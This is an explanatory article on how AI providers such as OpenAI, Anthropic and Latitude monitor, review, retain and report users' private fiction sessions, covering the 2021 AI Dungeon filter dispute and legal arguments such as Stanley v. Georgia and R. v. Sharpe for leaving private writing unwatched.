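# Safety monitoring of private creative sessions with generative models

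## How a private session with a model is monitored

Many people use generative models, programs that produce text or images on request, to draft stories, play a character opposite the model, extend other authors' fictional worlds or write erotica. A private creative session is one that the user has not published or shared. The provider, the company that runs the app or the model, can still scan the session, store it, give it to staff to read and pass it to the police. Sometimes one company runs the app and another runs the model, as with AI Dungeon, a text game whose players quarrelled with its maker over a new filter in 2021.

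A private session with a model is only partly comparable to older forms of writing. A platform that removes a social network post can claim to protect the people who would have seen it, but a private session has no audience besides its author. In that respect it resembles a diary, except that a company stores it on its own servers. A prompt has a recipient, as a letter does, but the recipient is the provider's own model, which then writes half the text. A provider that limits such a session is therefore restricting both a customer and its own product.

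### How much of the traffic is fiction

Outsiders can only roughly measure how much fiction people write with chatbots. In *AI Fiction in the Wild*, Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh (2026) examined more than 500,000 English-language conversations with ChatGPT and found some form of fiction in over a third of them, including role-play, fan fiction and erotica. The conversations come from the first release of WildChat, a public dataset that the Allen Institute for AI collected, with consent, from volunteers who used ChatGPT through a page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. These volunteers are an unusual group, and heavy users dominate the fiction in the dataset. Some of them asked for variations on one story for months, so the share of users who write fiction is probably well below the share of conversations that contain it.

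In the ChatGPT logs studied in *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), participants treated the model as an assistant or adviser in most turns. Email drafting made up about 11% of the assistant conversations, and language tasks, mostly translation, made up another 11%. Participants treated the model as a companion less often, though that use grew over the period.

Companion apps, where people carry on a continuing relationship or role-play with an artificial character, attract a different group of users. Studies of these apps tend to identify themes rather than report percentages. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) found that storytelling and character role-play were among the main topics in donated conversations, along with emotional support. Reddit users quoted in *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (2026) describe using the app Character.AI to get past writer's block and to replay plots from shows they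 had watched. Young users in *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026) combined Character.AI with Wattpad, a site for amateur fiction.

Much of the gap comes from what each product is for. People also use general assistants for tasks such as translations and job applications, which lowers fiction's share of the total, while companion apps offer little besides characters. Providers' rules also affect which products people use. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* prohibits anyone from using Claude, the company's assistant, for erotic chats, and some of the people who want them presumably go elsewhere. One alternative is an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download. Running one at home gives people the most freedom for this kind of writing, but it also makes the writing hardest to count because no provider has a log.

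### From the reply to the flag

In an invented case, a ChatGPT user has spent three weeks writing a thriller. The narrator was fired from a warehouse and has begun to follow the manager who fired him. The story is in the first person and names no real town. The user once mentioned losing a job. Now the user asks for the chapter in which the narrator prepares to kill the manager, and wants the preparations to be convincing.

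OpenAI described what happens to such a request in *Our commitment to community safety*, posted on April 28, 2026. In 2025, the company had already described human review of flagged conversations and reports to the police, as Gizmodo reported in *OpenAI Gives Us a Glimpse of How It Monitors for Misuse*. The April post adds most of the steps in between.

Monitoring starts with the model's own reply. OpenAI trains ChatGPT to refuse instructions, tactics or planning that could meaningfully enable violence, and to leave operational detail out of discussions it otherwise permits. A thriller writer will probably get a tense chapter with vague preparations. This is a model-side limit, meaning a rule that stops the model from writing something, with no penalty for the user and no person reading the session. Anthropic likewise states in its policy that its safeguards may block a reply, but that a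 block does not by itself indicate a violation.

Two newer measures take more than the latest message into account. ChatGPT can draw on "safety summaries", notes that give it context about possible risk. In over 4,000 of OpenAI's own evaluations, these notes averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The lower accuracy score should worry novelists, because a note that attributed the narrator's plan to the user would affect the replies that followed. In October 2026, as Rijo reported in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (2026), the company also announced that ChatGPT would be able to end a chat when someone keeps fixating on hurting another person, a pattern that a long revenge novel could resemble.

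A second layer of software runs alongside the model. It includes classifiers, which are programs that score content for signs of a forbidden kind of material. OpenAI wrote in October 2025 that its classifiers assess text, images and audio in real time. The company also uses reasoning models, blocklists and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known abusive images. Hash-matching can't flag a newly written chapter because there is no known copy to match, so monitoring fiction depends mostly on classifiers and reasoning models, which have to judge meaning.

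If the result looks bad enough, the software flags the session, which triggers a further step. OpenAI looks for patterns across a long conversation, or across several, because a message that seems harmless alone may look different in sequence. In the thriller example, this can help or hurt the user, because three weeks of drafts are good evidence that the user is writing a book but also repeatedly show a man planning a murder.

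A false positive is a harmless session that a provider flags, penalises or refers. The share of flags that are false depends partly on the base rate, which is the share of all sessions or users that actually pose the danger the provider is looking for. When the base rate is tiny, even an accurate classifier can flag more harmless writers than dangerous users.

### Review, penalty and appeal

At OpenAI, a flag sends the session to trained staff, who look at the exchange, the surrounding conversation and the user's behaviour over time. The company says it uses human reviewers because automated systems can pick up a signal without capturing intent or nuance. A reviewer may dismiss the case, give it low priority, find a violation, or escalate it for closer review. The thriller is most likely to be recognised as fiction at this stage, because reviewers can read back to chapter one if they have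 time. The Pulitzer Center, a journalism funder, describes the reviewers in *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* as a tiny group that cannot keep up.

OpenAI typically warns the user or blocks the reply, and bans users only in a very limited set of cases, for "egregious behavior". In its April post, however, the company promises zero tolerance for anyone who uses its tools to help commit violence, and a ban can extend to the person's other accounts and to attempts to open new ones. *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*, published on November 16, 2026, announced measures to interrupt harmful behaviour and point people towards help. According to Technopolis News' *OpenAI launches CSAM detection tools and ChatGPT warnings* (2026), a user who seeks material that sexualises children now gets a warning screen and a 24-hour suspension, and repeat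 offenders risk permanent removal.

Anthropic's enforcement steps are similar: the company may warn users or throttle, limit, suspend or terminate their access. Its policy treats fiction unevenly. It bars sexualising minors "including in fictional settings or via roleplay", but exempts clearly disclosed fiction from the ban on impersonating real people. The rule on violence forbids users to "promote, trivialize, or glorify" gore and graphic violence and does not mention fiction. Under this wording, a safety reviewer would have to make a literary judgment about whether the murder chapter glorifies violence.

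Users can appeal a decision they think is wrong. According to an OpenAI help page, the email announcing a warning, suspension or closure includes an appeal link. The page also states that discussing a sensitive topic does not by itself mean permanent closure. Users may not learn why OpenAI acted, since its *Transparency & content moderation* says only that the company "may" give details and reasons.

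Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* page. It received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans, so roughly one appeal in ten succeeded. These figures are a poor guide to how often writers are banned by mistake, because the total number of bans also includes those for breaching the terms of service and the rules on supported regions, and the great majority of banned users never appealed. OpenAI's transparency page has no count of bans or appeals.

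### The police and the CyberTipline

In a few cases, OpenAI's staff see signs of potentially serious real-world harm and open a deeper investigation. They rate the risk against structured criteria, and mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. If they find an imminent and credible risk to others, the company notifies the police. A referral is a provider's own decision to pass a user's session to the police.

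OpenAI says its criteria are flexible because a person planning violence may never mention a target, means or timing. This is sensible, but it means reviewers cannot clear the thriller the easiest way, by noting that the chapter has no real victim and no date. They have to decide from their reading of the whole exchange.

Besides receiving referrals, police can request chats from the company. Under OpenAI's policy for government requests, in force since January 2026, American police need a warrant or its equivalent to obtain the content of chats, except in an emergency involving danger of death or serious injury. Anthropic also asks for valid legal process, with an exception for emergencies. OpenAI promises, with some exceptions, to tell users before it discloses their data in response to a government request, but the April post makes no such promise to people whom the company refers on its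 own initiative. According to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page, governments made 146 requests for content in the first half of 2026, while the company made over 200 referrals in the third quarter alone.

Companies handle suspected sexual exploitation of children differently, by filing CyberTipline reports with the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American clearinghouse, which passes them to the police. OpenAI sent 126,597 reports in the first half of 2026 and Anthropic sent 15,079. More than four-fifths of Anthropic's reports came from hash-matching, which detects files already known to be abusive. Anthropic says its detection is aimed at material that users upload.

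It is harder to tell which written stories Anthropic would report. Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) always includes images of real abuse, but countries differ on whether text alone counts. Anthropic commits to reporting CSAM, activity that helps to produce or spread it, and cases in which a child may be at imminent risk. A story that sexualises an invented child clearly breaks its rules, and the writer can lose their account. Whether Anthropic also reports the story depends on whether it treats the text as CSAM, which its policy leaves open.

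### What the providers keep

Retention is how long a provider keeps a session, including any time after the user deletes it. The terms below are for consumer accounts and come from OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* and Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*

| Session | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Saved | Until the user deletes it | As long as reasonably necessary; the user can delete it at any time |
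| Deleted | Erased within 30 days, unless already de-identified or needed for security or legal reasons | Erased within 30 days, unless needed for legal reasons, disputes or enforcement |
| Flagged | No separate period given | Text up to 2 years, classifier scores up to 7 |
| Temporary or incognito | Copy kept up to 30 days for safety | Not used to improve the model |
| Used for training | Covered by the de-identified exception above | De-identified, up to 5 years |

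The row on flagged sessions matters most for a writer. Anthropic's two-year retention period applies once its automated systems flag a session. On that wording, Anthropic keeps a wrongly flagged session as long as a correctly flagged one, even if a reviewer later finds nothing wrong with the chapter. OpenAI gives no retention period for flagged sessions, and its security exception could cover a short period or a very long one.

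Deleted chats have also been kept for reasons unrelated to the user's conduct. During OpenAI's litigation with The New York Times, a court ordered the company to keep chats that users had deleted.

Writers who use a smaller company's app may have two sets of terms to read, the app's and the model maker's. Some businesses pay for access to a model under an agreement that its maker stores nothing. Since June 2026, Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* has required even these customers to accept 30 days of storage if they want to use the company's most capable models. Anthropic's reason is that some attacks become visible only across many requests.

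### Two reasons to read a session

In human review, a provider's staff or contractors read sessions either to enforce the rules or to improve the model. Reviewers enforcing the rules read flagged text and can act against the user's account. By default, Anthropic employees can see a conversation only if the user has shared it as feedback or if enforcement requires it, and then only designated safety staff with a need to know can see it.

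Providers may read ordinary sessions to find out where the model does badly, without suspecting the user of anything. Anthropic's *I would like to input sensitive data into my chats with Claude* says the company asks users' permission for this, unlinks chats from users' identities before anyone reads them, and limits access to a small number of people. Removing the name from a chat does not remove what the user typed into it, and the ChatGPT prompts in leaked documents that Cox described in *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (2026) included sensitive personal details. Reading users' chats, whether prompted by suspicion or meant to improve the model, can have a chilling effect, in which people give up lawful writing or reading because they think someone is watching.

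Users can opt out of having their chats used to improve the model, but not out of safety monitoring. OpenAI doesn't train on temporary chats, but it may still keep a copy for safety purposes. Anthropic may use conversations flagged by its classifiers for enforcement, safety research and training its safety models, even if the user has opted out of model training.

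## The AI Dungeon filter dispute of 2021

In April 2021, AI Dungeon players learned that employees of Latitude, the Utah startup that ran the game, could read their private stories to enforce the rules and to improve a new filter. OpenAI supplied the model that wrote the stories with the players.

### A game with one supplier

Nick Walton, a student at Brigham Young University, built AI Dungeon at a hackathon in the spring of 2019. He had recently started playing Dungeons & Dragons with his brothers and wanted a digital dungeon master that would let players try anything, according to *2019*, a history of the game from the series 50 Years of Text Games. A player types an action or a line of dialogue, and the model continues the story. Players can edit the result, undo it or ask for another. An improved version released in December 2019 attracted 100,000 players in a week and over a million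 by February 2020.

The early versions ran on GPT-2, an OpenAI model that anyone could download. When data transfers cost $50,000 in three days, Walton took the game offline and helped fans share the files so they could play on their own computers. In July 2020, Latitude added GPT-3, a much larger model that made the stories far more coherent. Latitude could not run GPT-3 itself or share its files with players, because OpenAI sold access to the model as a service. Latitude sent OpenAI the text of a story and got back a continuation, so every turn a player took with GPT-3 passed through OpenAI's systems.

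OpenAI required most customers to use its filters against profanity, hate speech and sexual content but exempted Latitude, according to Wired's *It Began as an AI-Fueled Dungeon Game. It Got Much Darker* (2021). Players had been writing sexual stories since soon after the launch. Others complained that the model introduced sexual content unprompted, and some reported that it wrote children into sexual scenes. Latitude added an optional "safe mode" that filtered out suggestions containing certain words. As late as February 2021, Walton told Utah Business that the company did not intend to police players' stories and would rather help people avoid content they didn't want to see.

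### The unannounced test

Latitude began testing a new filter on April 26, 2021, without telling players. Some of them got an error message in the middle of a sexual story and speculated about censorship. In a blog post the next day, Latitude explained that it was trying to stop sexual content involving minors, including in fantasy stories. It promised to keep allowing consensual adult content, violence and profanity.

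Players soon collected false positives. The best known was a warning triggered by a mention of an "8-year-old laptop". In Vice's *Text Adventure Game Community In Chaos Over Moderators Reading Their Erotica*, one player said the filter had flagged a story about a ballerina with a twisted ankle, right after a swear word. In another of this player's stories, the filter stopped the model from mentioning a mother's children, so she couldn't hug them goodbye before work. Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study* describes the filter as a blocklist. The laptop example fits that description, because a program that only matches words can easily mistake a computer's age for a child's. Players also posted screenshots of passages the filter should have caught but missed.

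The filter's error rate is harder to establish. Players share absurd flags and have little reason to share correct ones, so forum screenshots are poor evidence of it. Screen Rant (2021) found that the system mostly worked and that false flags seemed to be the exception. But AI Dungeon's *OpenAI and Filters*, Latitude's later apology, says false positives made it difficult to create stories even for players who understood the rules. Latitude's admission carries more weight because it had the logs, although the admission also supports its complaint that OpenAI had rushed the company. The apology doesn't give the number of flags, bans or mistaken bans.

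### Staff in the private stories

Latitude also disclosed in the blog post that it reviewed flagged content to improve the filter, enforce its policies and comply with the law. It explained on Discord, a chat service where the players gathered, that a reviewer would stop reading if the flag looked wrong. If the flag looked right, the reviewer might go through the user's other stories for signs of prohibited use. Walton told Vice that a Latitude developer looked at a story only in the "very few cases" that broke the terms of service.

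Despite that assurance, each false positive that reached a reviewer exposed a harmless player's writing, even if no penalty followed. The reviewer had to read at least part of the story to discover that the flag was wrong. The procedure also combined the two kinds of human review, so a developer who opened a story to check the filter's accuracy could end up investigating everything else the player had written.

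Some players' stories were unusually personal. One man told Vice that he used the game to explore sexual fantasies his wife did not share, without being unfaithful to her. A survivor of child sexual abuse used it to work through that experience, because a player can pause or rewrite a scene at will. This player compared the change to discovering "a hidden camera in the bedroom". Another player, who claimed to have written more than a million words with the game, told Wired that the community felt betrayed.

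Many of the angry players accepted a ban on sexual content involving minors, and some accepted that Latitude should police public stories. They objected to employees reading private stories. Others worried that enforcement could keep expanding. One wrote on Discord that almost everyone might accept the current ban, but that this possibility made it hard to commit to the product.

Players protested loudly, and some of the protest was organised. The game's rating on Google's app store, once as high as 4.8, fell to 2.6 within weeks. Players were deliberately driving it down, so the fall reflects their anger more than the number of people who had stopped enjoying the game. The unofficial Discord server became so busy that its moderators effectively closed it so they could sleep. Players also announced on social media that they had cancelled their subscriptions, but Latitude released no figures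 to confirm how many did. Three weeks after the blog post, Utah Business wrote that the company had done nothing to address the community's concerns.

Some players had already turned to NovelAI, a new service that promised encrypted stories and few limits on what people could write. Its Discord server grew from zero to more than 6,000 members within days of Latitude's announcement, before the product had reached its first test version. CoreWeave, which supplied NovelAI's computing power, later reported that the service had 40,000 registered users and more than 10,000 active subscribers. CoreWeave was advertising its own services, but the figures are plausible, since AI Dungeon had more than 20,000 players a day according to OpenAI's website.

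NovelAI offered privacy and freedom from filters, but its users gave up some quality. Its main model had about 6 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, compared with 175 billion for the full GPT-3. Many people signed up anyway, which suggests that they cared a good deal about what NovelAI offered. Because it offered both privacy and freedom from filters, it's unclear which mattered more to them, and some may have kept playing AI Dungeon too.

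### Who started it, and who could end it

OpenAI and Latitude gave different accounts of how the dispute began. OpenAI told Wired that in April a new monitoring system had detected players typing words that caused the game to generate sexual encounters involving children. OpenAI then asked Latitude to take immediate action. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that some moderation decisions were difficult, "but not this one".

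According to Latitude, it became aware in early 2021 of stories that players had published, and it opened the talks with OpenAI itself. OpenAI then changed its content policy to prohibit such material, a decision Latitude says it agreed with.

Both accounts could be partly true. Latitude may have raised the published stories first, and OpenAI may then have found more in the traffic. The difference matters to writers because a company can find published stories without opening anyone's drafts, whereas OpenAI's monitoring looked at what players typed. If OpenAI's account is right, its software was probably scanning unpublished stories before Latitude told anyone that private play could lead to review. Each company had a reason to prefer its own version. OpenAI was selling a new commercial service and wanted to look vigilant, while Latitude wrote its account after it had changed suppliers and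 could put much of the blame on the old one.

Latitude and OpenAI agreed on banning sexual content about children but disagreed over how to enforce the ban. Latitude's staff had already banned players they caught generating such content, a spokesperson told Wired. Latitude says OpenAI let it choose between building its own filter in a very short time and adopting OpenAI's, which blocked sex and fantasy violence, both common in adventure stories. Latitude chose to build its own and launched it in a hurry. The company wrote that "the risk of getting shut down was real."

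Because OpenAI was its only supplier, Latitude could not bargain or move the affected stories to another model while it tested a better filter. If OpenAI had cut it off, the game would have lost the model its subscribers were paying for, and no other supplier offered a close substitute. By early May, Latitude had also lost its choice of filter. An OpenAI spokesperson told Wired that the company now had to use OpenAI's filtering technology.

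Latitude later wrote that OpenAI's rules had also required it to moderate players' stories manually. Its April blog post had presented the reviews as a way to enforce "our policies", so players directed their anger at Latitude, which they paid. They had no contract with OpenAI and little way of knowing how much of the new moderation OpenAI had required. If Latitude's account is accurate, it could not have stopped reading private stories without OpenAI's consent, even if it had wanted to.

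### Bans for words the player had not written

Latitude's first system banned some accounts automatically. Some of the banned players had not written the offending text, because the model had.

The model produced forbidden content because of its training data. OpenAI had trained the base model on an enormous amount of text, much of it from the web. Latitude then fine-tuned it, which means training it further on a smaller collection, to write in the style of an adventure game. For the December 2019 version, Walton had used interactive stories scraped from ChooseYourStory, a digital gamebook site. In 2021, community members found unsafe material in the game's fine-tuning data. Latitude removed it and trained a new model, then found that OpenAI's base model also contained unsafe data, which Latitude could not remove. The model continued to produce forbidden content in players' stories.

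The design of the game probably made this worse. To keep a plot coherent, AI Dungeon sent the model the latest exchanges with the player's new line, so the model's earlier sentences became part of the next request. A filter that checked the whole request could flag the player for text the model had written. An anonymous commenter on Techdirt's case study recalled that a player who fed the model's own text back to it to get the next passage was banned automatically.

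Latitude could have replied that players can delete what the model writes, so anyone who keeps a forbidden passage and continues from it has adopted it. This argument is reasonable against a player who does so repeatedly, but much weaker against one who hits "continue" without reading closely or whose account the system closes before they can react. Screen Rant reported that innocent scenes with child characters had turned sexual without prompting, and an automatic ban is hardest to defend in that situation.

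*The Ethics of AI in Games* (2023) criticises Latitude for making users solely responsible for stories that its own algorithm had helped to write. It recommends that developers of such games set out a chain of responsibility for the model's output and give players tools to deal with unwanted content.

### The exposed adventures

While players were arguing about whether Latitude's staff should read their stories, they learned that a security flaw had already allowed an outsider to read them. The *AI Dungeon Public Disclosure Vulnerability Report* (2021), by a security researcher who goes by AetherDevSecOps, describes how the flaw made unpublished adventures readable in bulk, including some from as far back as December 2019. The researcher had found and reported the same flaw once before, and Latitude had fixed it, but it had come back. This time the researcher downloaded adventures from four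 days in April, told the developers, and published the report after the fix. They said they had deleted the data.

Before deleting the data, the researcher measured how much of it was sexual. They excluded the model's replies and the opening prompts and kept no more than five adventures per user, leaving 188,000 adventures with 3.9 million player inputs. In 31.4% of the adventures, the player had typed at least one word with only a sexual use. The share rose to 46.3% when the researcher included words that are sexual only in some contexts.

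The researcher called these figures lower bounds because the word list was incomplete. The larger figure could also be too high, since a single ambiguous word was enough to count a whole adventure. Vice's summary that roughly half of the game's content was porn therefore goes well beyond what the method supports. The researcher did not measure sexual content involving minors, so the report does not show how much of the material Latitude was looking for existed. It does show that the filter was searching for one forbidden category among tens of thousands of other sexual stories, most of them presumably about adults. Reviewers who opened the filter's false positives were therefore likely to see a good deal of permitted erotica.

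The researcher concluded that someone who stole these stories could use them for blackmail, much like data stolen from an adult website. The researcher also objected to Latitude's new review policy because players now had to consider whether each line was appropriate before writing it.

Latitude waited nearly six months to notify its users of the API vulnerability, Gizmodo (2021) reported. The exposed data included usernames and unpublished stories, but no passwords or email addresses. In *2021 API Vulnerability*, Latitude says that as far as it knows, only the researcher used the flaw to access data, and concedes that it took too long to disclose the incident.

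### The excerpts on 4chan

On May 27, 2021, Latitude learned that someone had posted around 100 excerpts from players' stories on 4chan, an anonymous message board. AI Dungeon's *Taskup Data Incident* traces the leak to Taskup, a company Latitude had never used. The leak did not come from the flaw the researcher found, though people often confuse the two.

To improve its detection of written sexual content involving children, OpenAI hired a data-labelling company to label examples. That company used Taskup, which employed the contractor who posted the excerpts. Some of the examples came from AI Dungeon, and Latitude says OpenAI had shared them without its knowledge or permission. A player's private story could therefore pass from Latitude to OpenAI, and then through two more companies to a stranger. OpenAI told Latitude that it had stopped sending samples to the labelling company.

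The contractor also claimed to have information that could identify one player. Nobody published it. Latitude said the information may have come from real names and places the player typed into a story.

Players again heard about the problem late. Latitude's lawyers advised it to say nothing publicly until it had reported the leak in every jurisdiction covered by the GDPR, the European data protection law. Latitude now considers that advice mistaken. It also needed approval from OpenAI, its supplier, for its public communications at the time, and says this took longer than it would have liked. OpenAI, whose contractor chain had leaked the stories, therefore had some control over when the players who wrote them found out. This account, including its description of OpenAI's investigation, comes only from Latitude.

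### August 2021 and the Walls Approach

In mid-August 2021, Latitude announced a new arrangement with OpenAI. Requests that triggered OpenAI's filter had previously stopped the game, but Latitude's own models would now handle them so that players could continue. Latitude warned that these models would respond more slowly. The change gave players more freedom, because OpenAI's filter blocked more than Latitude's own rules did, and it made Latitude less dependent on a single company. A later Latitude roadmap lists a new version of its Griffin model built on GPT-J, the openly available model that NovelAI had used. OpenAI is no longer Latitude's main supplier.

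Latitude ended manual moderation in the same month, saying that it agreed with players who called the practice an invasion of privacy. It is unknown whether children lost any protection as a result, because nobody published a count of real abuse that the reviews had prevented or missed, or said whether a reviewer had ever found a player who was harming a child. The dispute is good evidence of how a hurried filter and unexpected human review affect a community of writers, but it doesn't show whether better-run reviews would have been worth the intrusion.

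Latitude admitted in its apology that its decisions in 2021 had hurt many players and broken their trust, which was slow to return. When the game was released on Steam in the summer of 2022, most complaints were about its price, but some players again raised the reading of private stories, as TechRaptor's *AI Dungeon Steam Release Prompts Community Backlash* (2022) reported. Latitude replied that it had stopped reading them.

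Latitude calls its present policy the "Walls Approach". According to its *How does content moderation work?*, the company does not flag, suspend or ban anyone for what they do in unpublished, single-player stories. Instead, it stops the model from generating content that promotes or glorifies the sexual exploitation of children. The game produces several possible replies for each turn, so that if one fails the filter it can deliver another. If none passes, the player gets a message explaining this and suggesting ways to continue. Latitude says that no human reviews such cases.

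Published stories fall under much stricter rules. Latitude's *Community Guidelines* prohibit publishing incest and non-consensual sex, among other things, and the company can remove a story, restrict its author's right to publish or, in serious cases, ban the author from the platform. These rules do not apply to private stories, so a player can write a dark novel about sexual coercion and face these penalties only if they publish it.

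Staff may still read a player's private text if the player gives permission for technical support or sends feedback that includes the current prompt, according to Latitude's *Does the team behind AI Dungeon read my unpublished content?*. Latitude's *What are the AI Safety Settings?* describes a pop-up that appears when the filter blocks a story, with a button for players who think the block is a mistake. Pressing the button lets them play on, but it also sends the story, without their name, for review to improve the filter. A player who just wants to continue might not realise that they have agreed to share the story.

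Latitude also encrypts private stories on its servers and states in *What's the difference between Published, Unlisted, and Private Visibility?* that even its staff cannot see them. But the model can't process encrypted text, so the system has to decrypt parts of a story each time it generates a reply. Players therefore still have to trust Latitude, and any outside company that runs the model, with readable text. Latitude says it now holds its technology partners to much stricter data protection terms than it did in 2021.

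## The case for leaving private fiction unwatched

Latitude stopped reading private stories only after a long dispute with its players. Legal scholars had argued against such monitoring well before anyone could write a story with a generative model. They held that people need somewhere to read, think and write unwatched, and that a private story concerns no one else until its author shares it.

### Room to think

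The best-known version of the argument is in *Intellectual Privacy*, by the American law professor Neil Richards (2008). Richards starts from a familiar reason for protecting free speech, that society benefits from new and unpopular ideas. People develop these ideas over time by reading, talking to friends they trust and writing drafts they may throw away. If they suspect that someone is watching at this stage, they will probably stick to safe ideas, and freedom of speech is worth little to a person who has nothing unusual to say. Richards concludes that the law should protect this earlier stage too. His theory "begins with the freedom of thought and radiates outwards" to cover private spaces, the right to read and confidential communications.

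The step about an audience is a claim about how people behave, so the argument depends partly on evidence of chilling effects. The argument also fits some sessions better than others. A person who replays the same romance every night for a year is probably not developing an idea the public will ever hear. The case for protecting sessions that plainly won't produce such an idea is weak, even though a defender could reply that no reviewer can tell in advance which ones will.

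Julie Cohen, another American law professor, had made a related argument about reading in *A Right to Read Anonymously* (1996). Publishers were then planning software that would control access to digital texts and could record who read what. Cohen argued that reading is so closely connected to speech and thought that the First Amendment's protection of free speech should extend to reading anonymously. She thought it might even be unconstitutional to punish someone who tampered with the software only to keep their reading private. Carver (2015) notes in *The Right to Read Anonymously* that Cohen credited libraries and librarians with protecting this freedom in the past.

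Both arguments apply to a session with a model. The user writes part of the text, which is the kind of drafting Richards wants to protect, and reads the rest, so Cohen's argument about reading applies too. A log of the session records both the writing and the reading, including which of the model's suggestions the user kept.

Both scholars worried about companies as well as the government. Cohen's article opens by describing a freedom to form opinions without "intrusive oversight by governmental or private entities". The First Amendment restrains only the government, so OpenAI can read a customer's story without violating it. For that reason, both scholars also asked for legislation. Cohen wanted Congress to shield people's reading habits from scrutiny. Richards told the philosopher Evan Selinger, in *What is intellectual privacy, and how yours is being violated*, that records of reading,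 thinking and communications should get "special, legally protected care".

### Three reels in a desk drawer

*Stanley v. Georgia* (1969) is the US Supreme Court decision that best supports leaving private fiction unwatched. Police had a warrant to search Robert Stanley's house for evidence of illegal bookmaking. They found very little, but they also found three reels of film in a bedroom desk drawer. They watched the films on a projector they found in his living room, decided they were obscene and arrested him. A Georgia jury convicted him of possessing obscene matter.

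The First Amendment does not protect obscenity, a category of sexual material, so Georgia argued that it could ban possession of it as it might ban possession of anything else harmful. The court assumed that the films were obscene and still reversed the conviction. Justice Thurgood Marshall wrote that a state has "no business" dictating what someone reads or watches alone at home. Stanley was entitled to "satisfy his intellectual and emotional needs" there, whether or not the films had any social worth. This reasoning covers the nightly romance better than Richards's does, because it doesn't require the romance to produce anything useful.

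Georgia also argued that obscene films might lead people to commit sexual crimes. Marshall found little evidence for this, and added that a state could no more ban private possession on that ground than it could ban chemistry books because a reader might use them to make liquor at home. The court treated distribution differently, because films in circulation might reach children or people who didn't want to see them.

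Later decisions kept the right narrow. The government may punish people who sell, transport or import obscene material, even when it is meant for private use. In *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990), the Supreme Court also allowed states to punish people who keep sexual images of real children at home. The Court reasoned that Ohio was trying to protect the children by destroying the market for such images, whereas Georgia had been trying to protect Stanley's mind.

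Because of these limits, *Stanley* offers little protection to most users of online models. The right to keep obscene material at home does not include a right to have someone supply it, and a hosted model supplies every paragraph over the internet. The saved story is also stored on a company's server rather than in the user's home.

### AI images on a home laptop

The chief recent test of *Stanley* is *United States v. Anderegg* (2026), decided by the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Wisconsin. Prosecutors allege that Steven Anderegg installed the image generator Stable Diffusion on his laptop and used it to make hundreds of realistic sexual images of children. They concede that the images in the case depict no actual child. They charged him with producing, distributing and possessing the images, and with sending them to a minor. A district judge dismissed the possession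 charge under *Stanley*, and on August 25, 2026 the appeals court unanimously upheld the dismissal.

The government argued that abusers could use such images to groom children, that the images might make abuse seem normal, and that a ban would shrink the market for real abuse images. It also argued that investigators can no longer reliably tell generated images from photographs. The Seventh Circuit answered that the Supreme Court had rejected all of these arguments in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), which struck down a ban on computer-generated images that were not obscene. Under that decision, the government could still try to prove a much more direct link to child abuse, but it had largely repeated its earlier arguments. The judges admitted to "some misgivings" about applying the 2002 precedent to current technology.

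The ruling helps people who want private material left unwatched, but it covers only possession. The charge of producing the images still stands. Someone who generates an obscene picture at home for private use both produces and possesses it, so they may have a right to keep it there and still face prosecution for making it.

The Anderegg investigation began when Meta, which owns Instagram, reported an account that had sent apparently AI-generated images to a minor. Police traced the account to him, and nobody had been scanning his laptop. Defenders of private sessions can point out that monitoring at the moment of sharing was enough to start the investigation. Their opponents can reply that, if the allegations are true, a man with a private collection had already contacted a child by the time anyone noticed.

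Judge John Lee, who wrote the decision, also wrote a separate opinion asking the Supreme Court for guidance. He noted that researchers had found hundreds of real abuse images in a major dataset used to train image generators, so demand for generated images might increase demand for real ones. The child-protection group PACT raised a similar objection in *Federal Appeals Court Holds that Home Possession of AI-Generated CSAM is Constitutionally* (2026), writing that the images are "not created in a vacuum". Calvert (2026), in *Modifying an Obscenity Law Exception Is a Must*, also called on the Supreme Court to clarify the law. Ramirez (2026), in *Illinois man charged under Wisconsin AI child porn law*, reports that prosecutors in Wisconsin state court have charged an Illinois man with possession under a new law on AI-generated images, and that his lawyers have raised constitutional objections.

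Several of these worries are much weaker for text. Writing a story doesn't require abusing a child, and investigators won't mistake it for a photograph and search for a real victim. But the concerns about grooming and about making abuse seem normal do apply to text, and courts outside the United States have taken them more seriously.

### The diary exception

The Supreme Court of Canada dealt more directly with private writing in *R. v. Sharpe* (2001). Canada's ban on child pornography covered images and also writing that advocated or counselled sexual crimes against children. The court upheld the ban but created an exception for any text or picture that a person makes alone and keeps to themselves, solely for their own use. It gave a teenager's confidential diary as an example. The exception covers making such material as well as possessing it, a protection that Anderegg has not received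 under *Stanley*.

The Supreme Court of Canada's reasoning supports a broader claim that freedom of thought covers the tools people think with. Chief Justice Beverley McLachlin wrote for the court that possessing expressive material lets people understand what others think and "consolidate" their own thought. She observed that people talk of "thinking aloud" because that is often what they are doing. A ban on private musings would therefore come "perilously close to criminalizing the mere articulation of thought".

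If writing is part of thinking, reading someone's notebook without permission intrudes on their thoughts as well as their property. Much the same reasoning applies to creative sessions with a model. A novelist who asks for a scene, dislikes it, changes the narrator's motive and asks again is using the model to find out what the novel is about. Someone who role-plays an argument with a dead parent may be using it to understand their own life in a similar way. The comparison with a notebook is persuasive when the user keeps steering the session, but weaker when they repeatedly type "continue" and read whatever appears.

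The exception would be hard to apply to a chatbot. It requires that the accused both created and held the material "alone", and a story saved on a provider's server probably isn't held alone. According to the Criminal Law Notebook, a Canadian legal reference site, only the creator and the people depicted may possess material under the private-use exceptions. A provider is neither, unless it counts as a creator.

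A story written with a model on the user's own computer has a better claim to the exception, because the court spoke of work made "through the efforts of a single person" and a program is not a person. But the court was lenient partly because it thought self-created work unlikely to change its creator's attitudes much, since the ideas were the creator's own. A model can introduce ideas that the user never had. A Canadian judge could decide either way, and the court in *Sharpe* expressly left questions about the edges of the exception to later courts.

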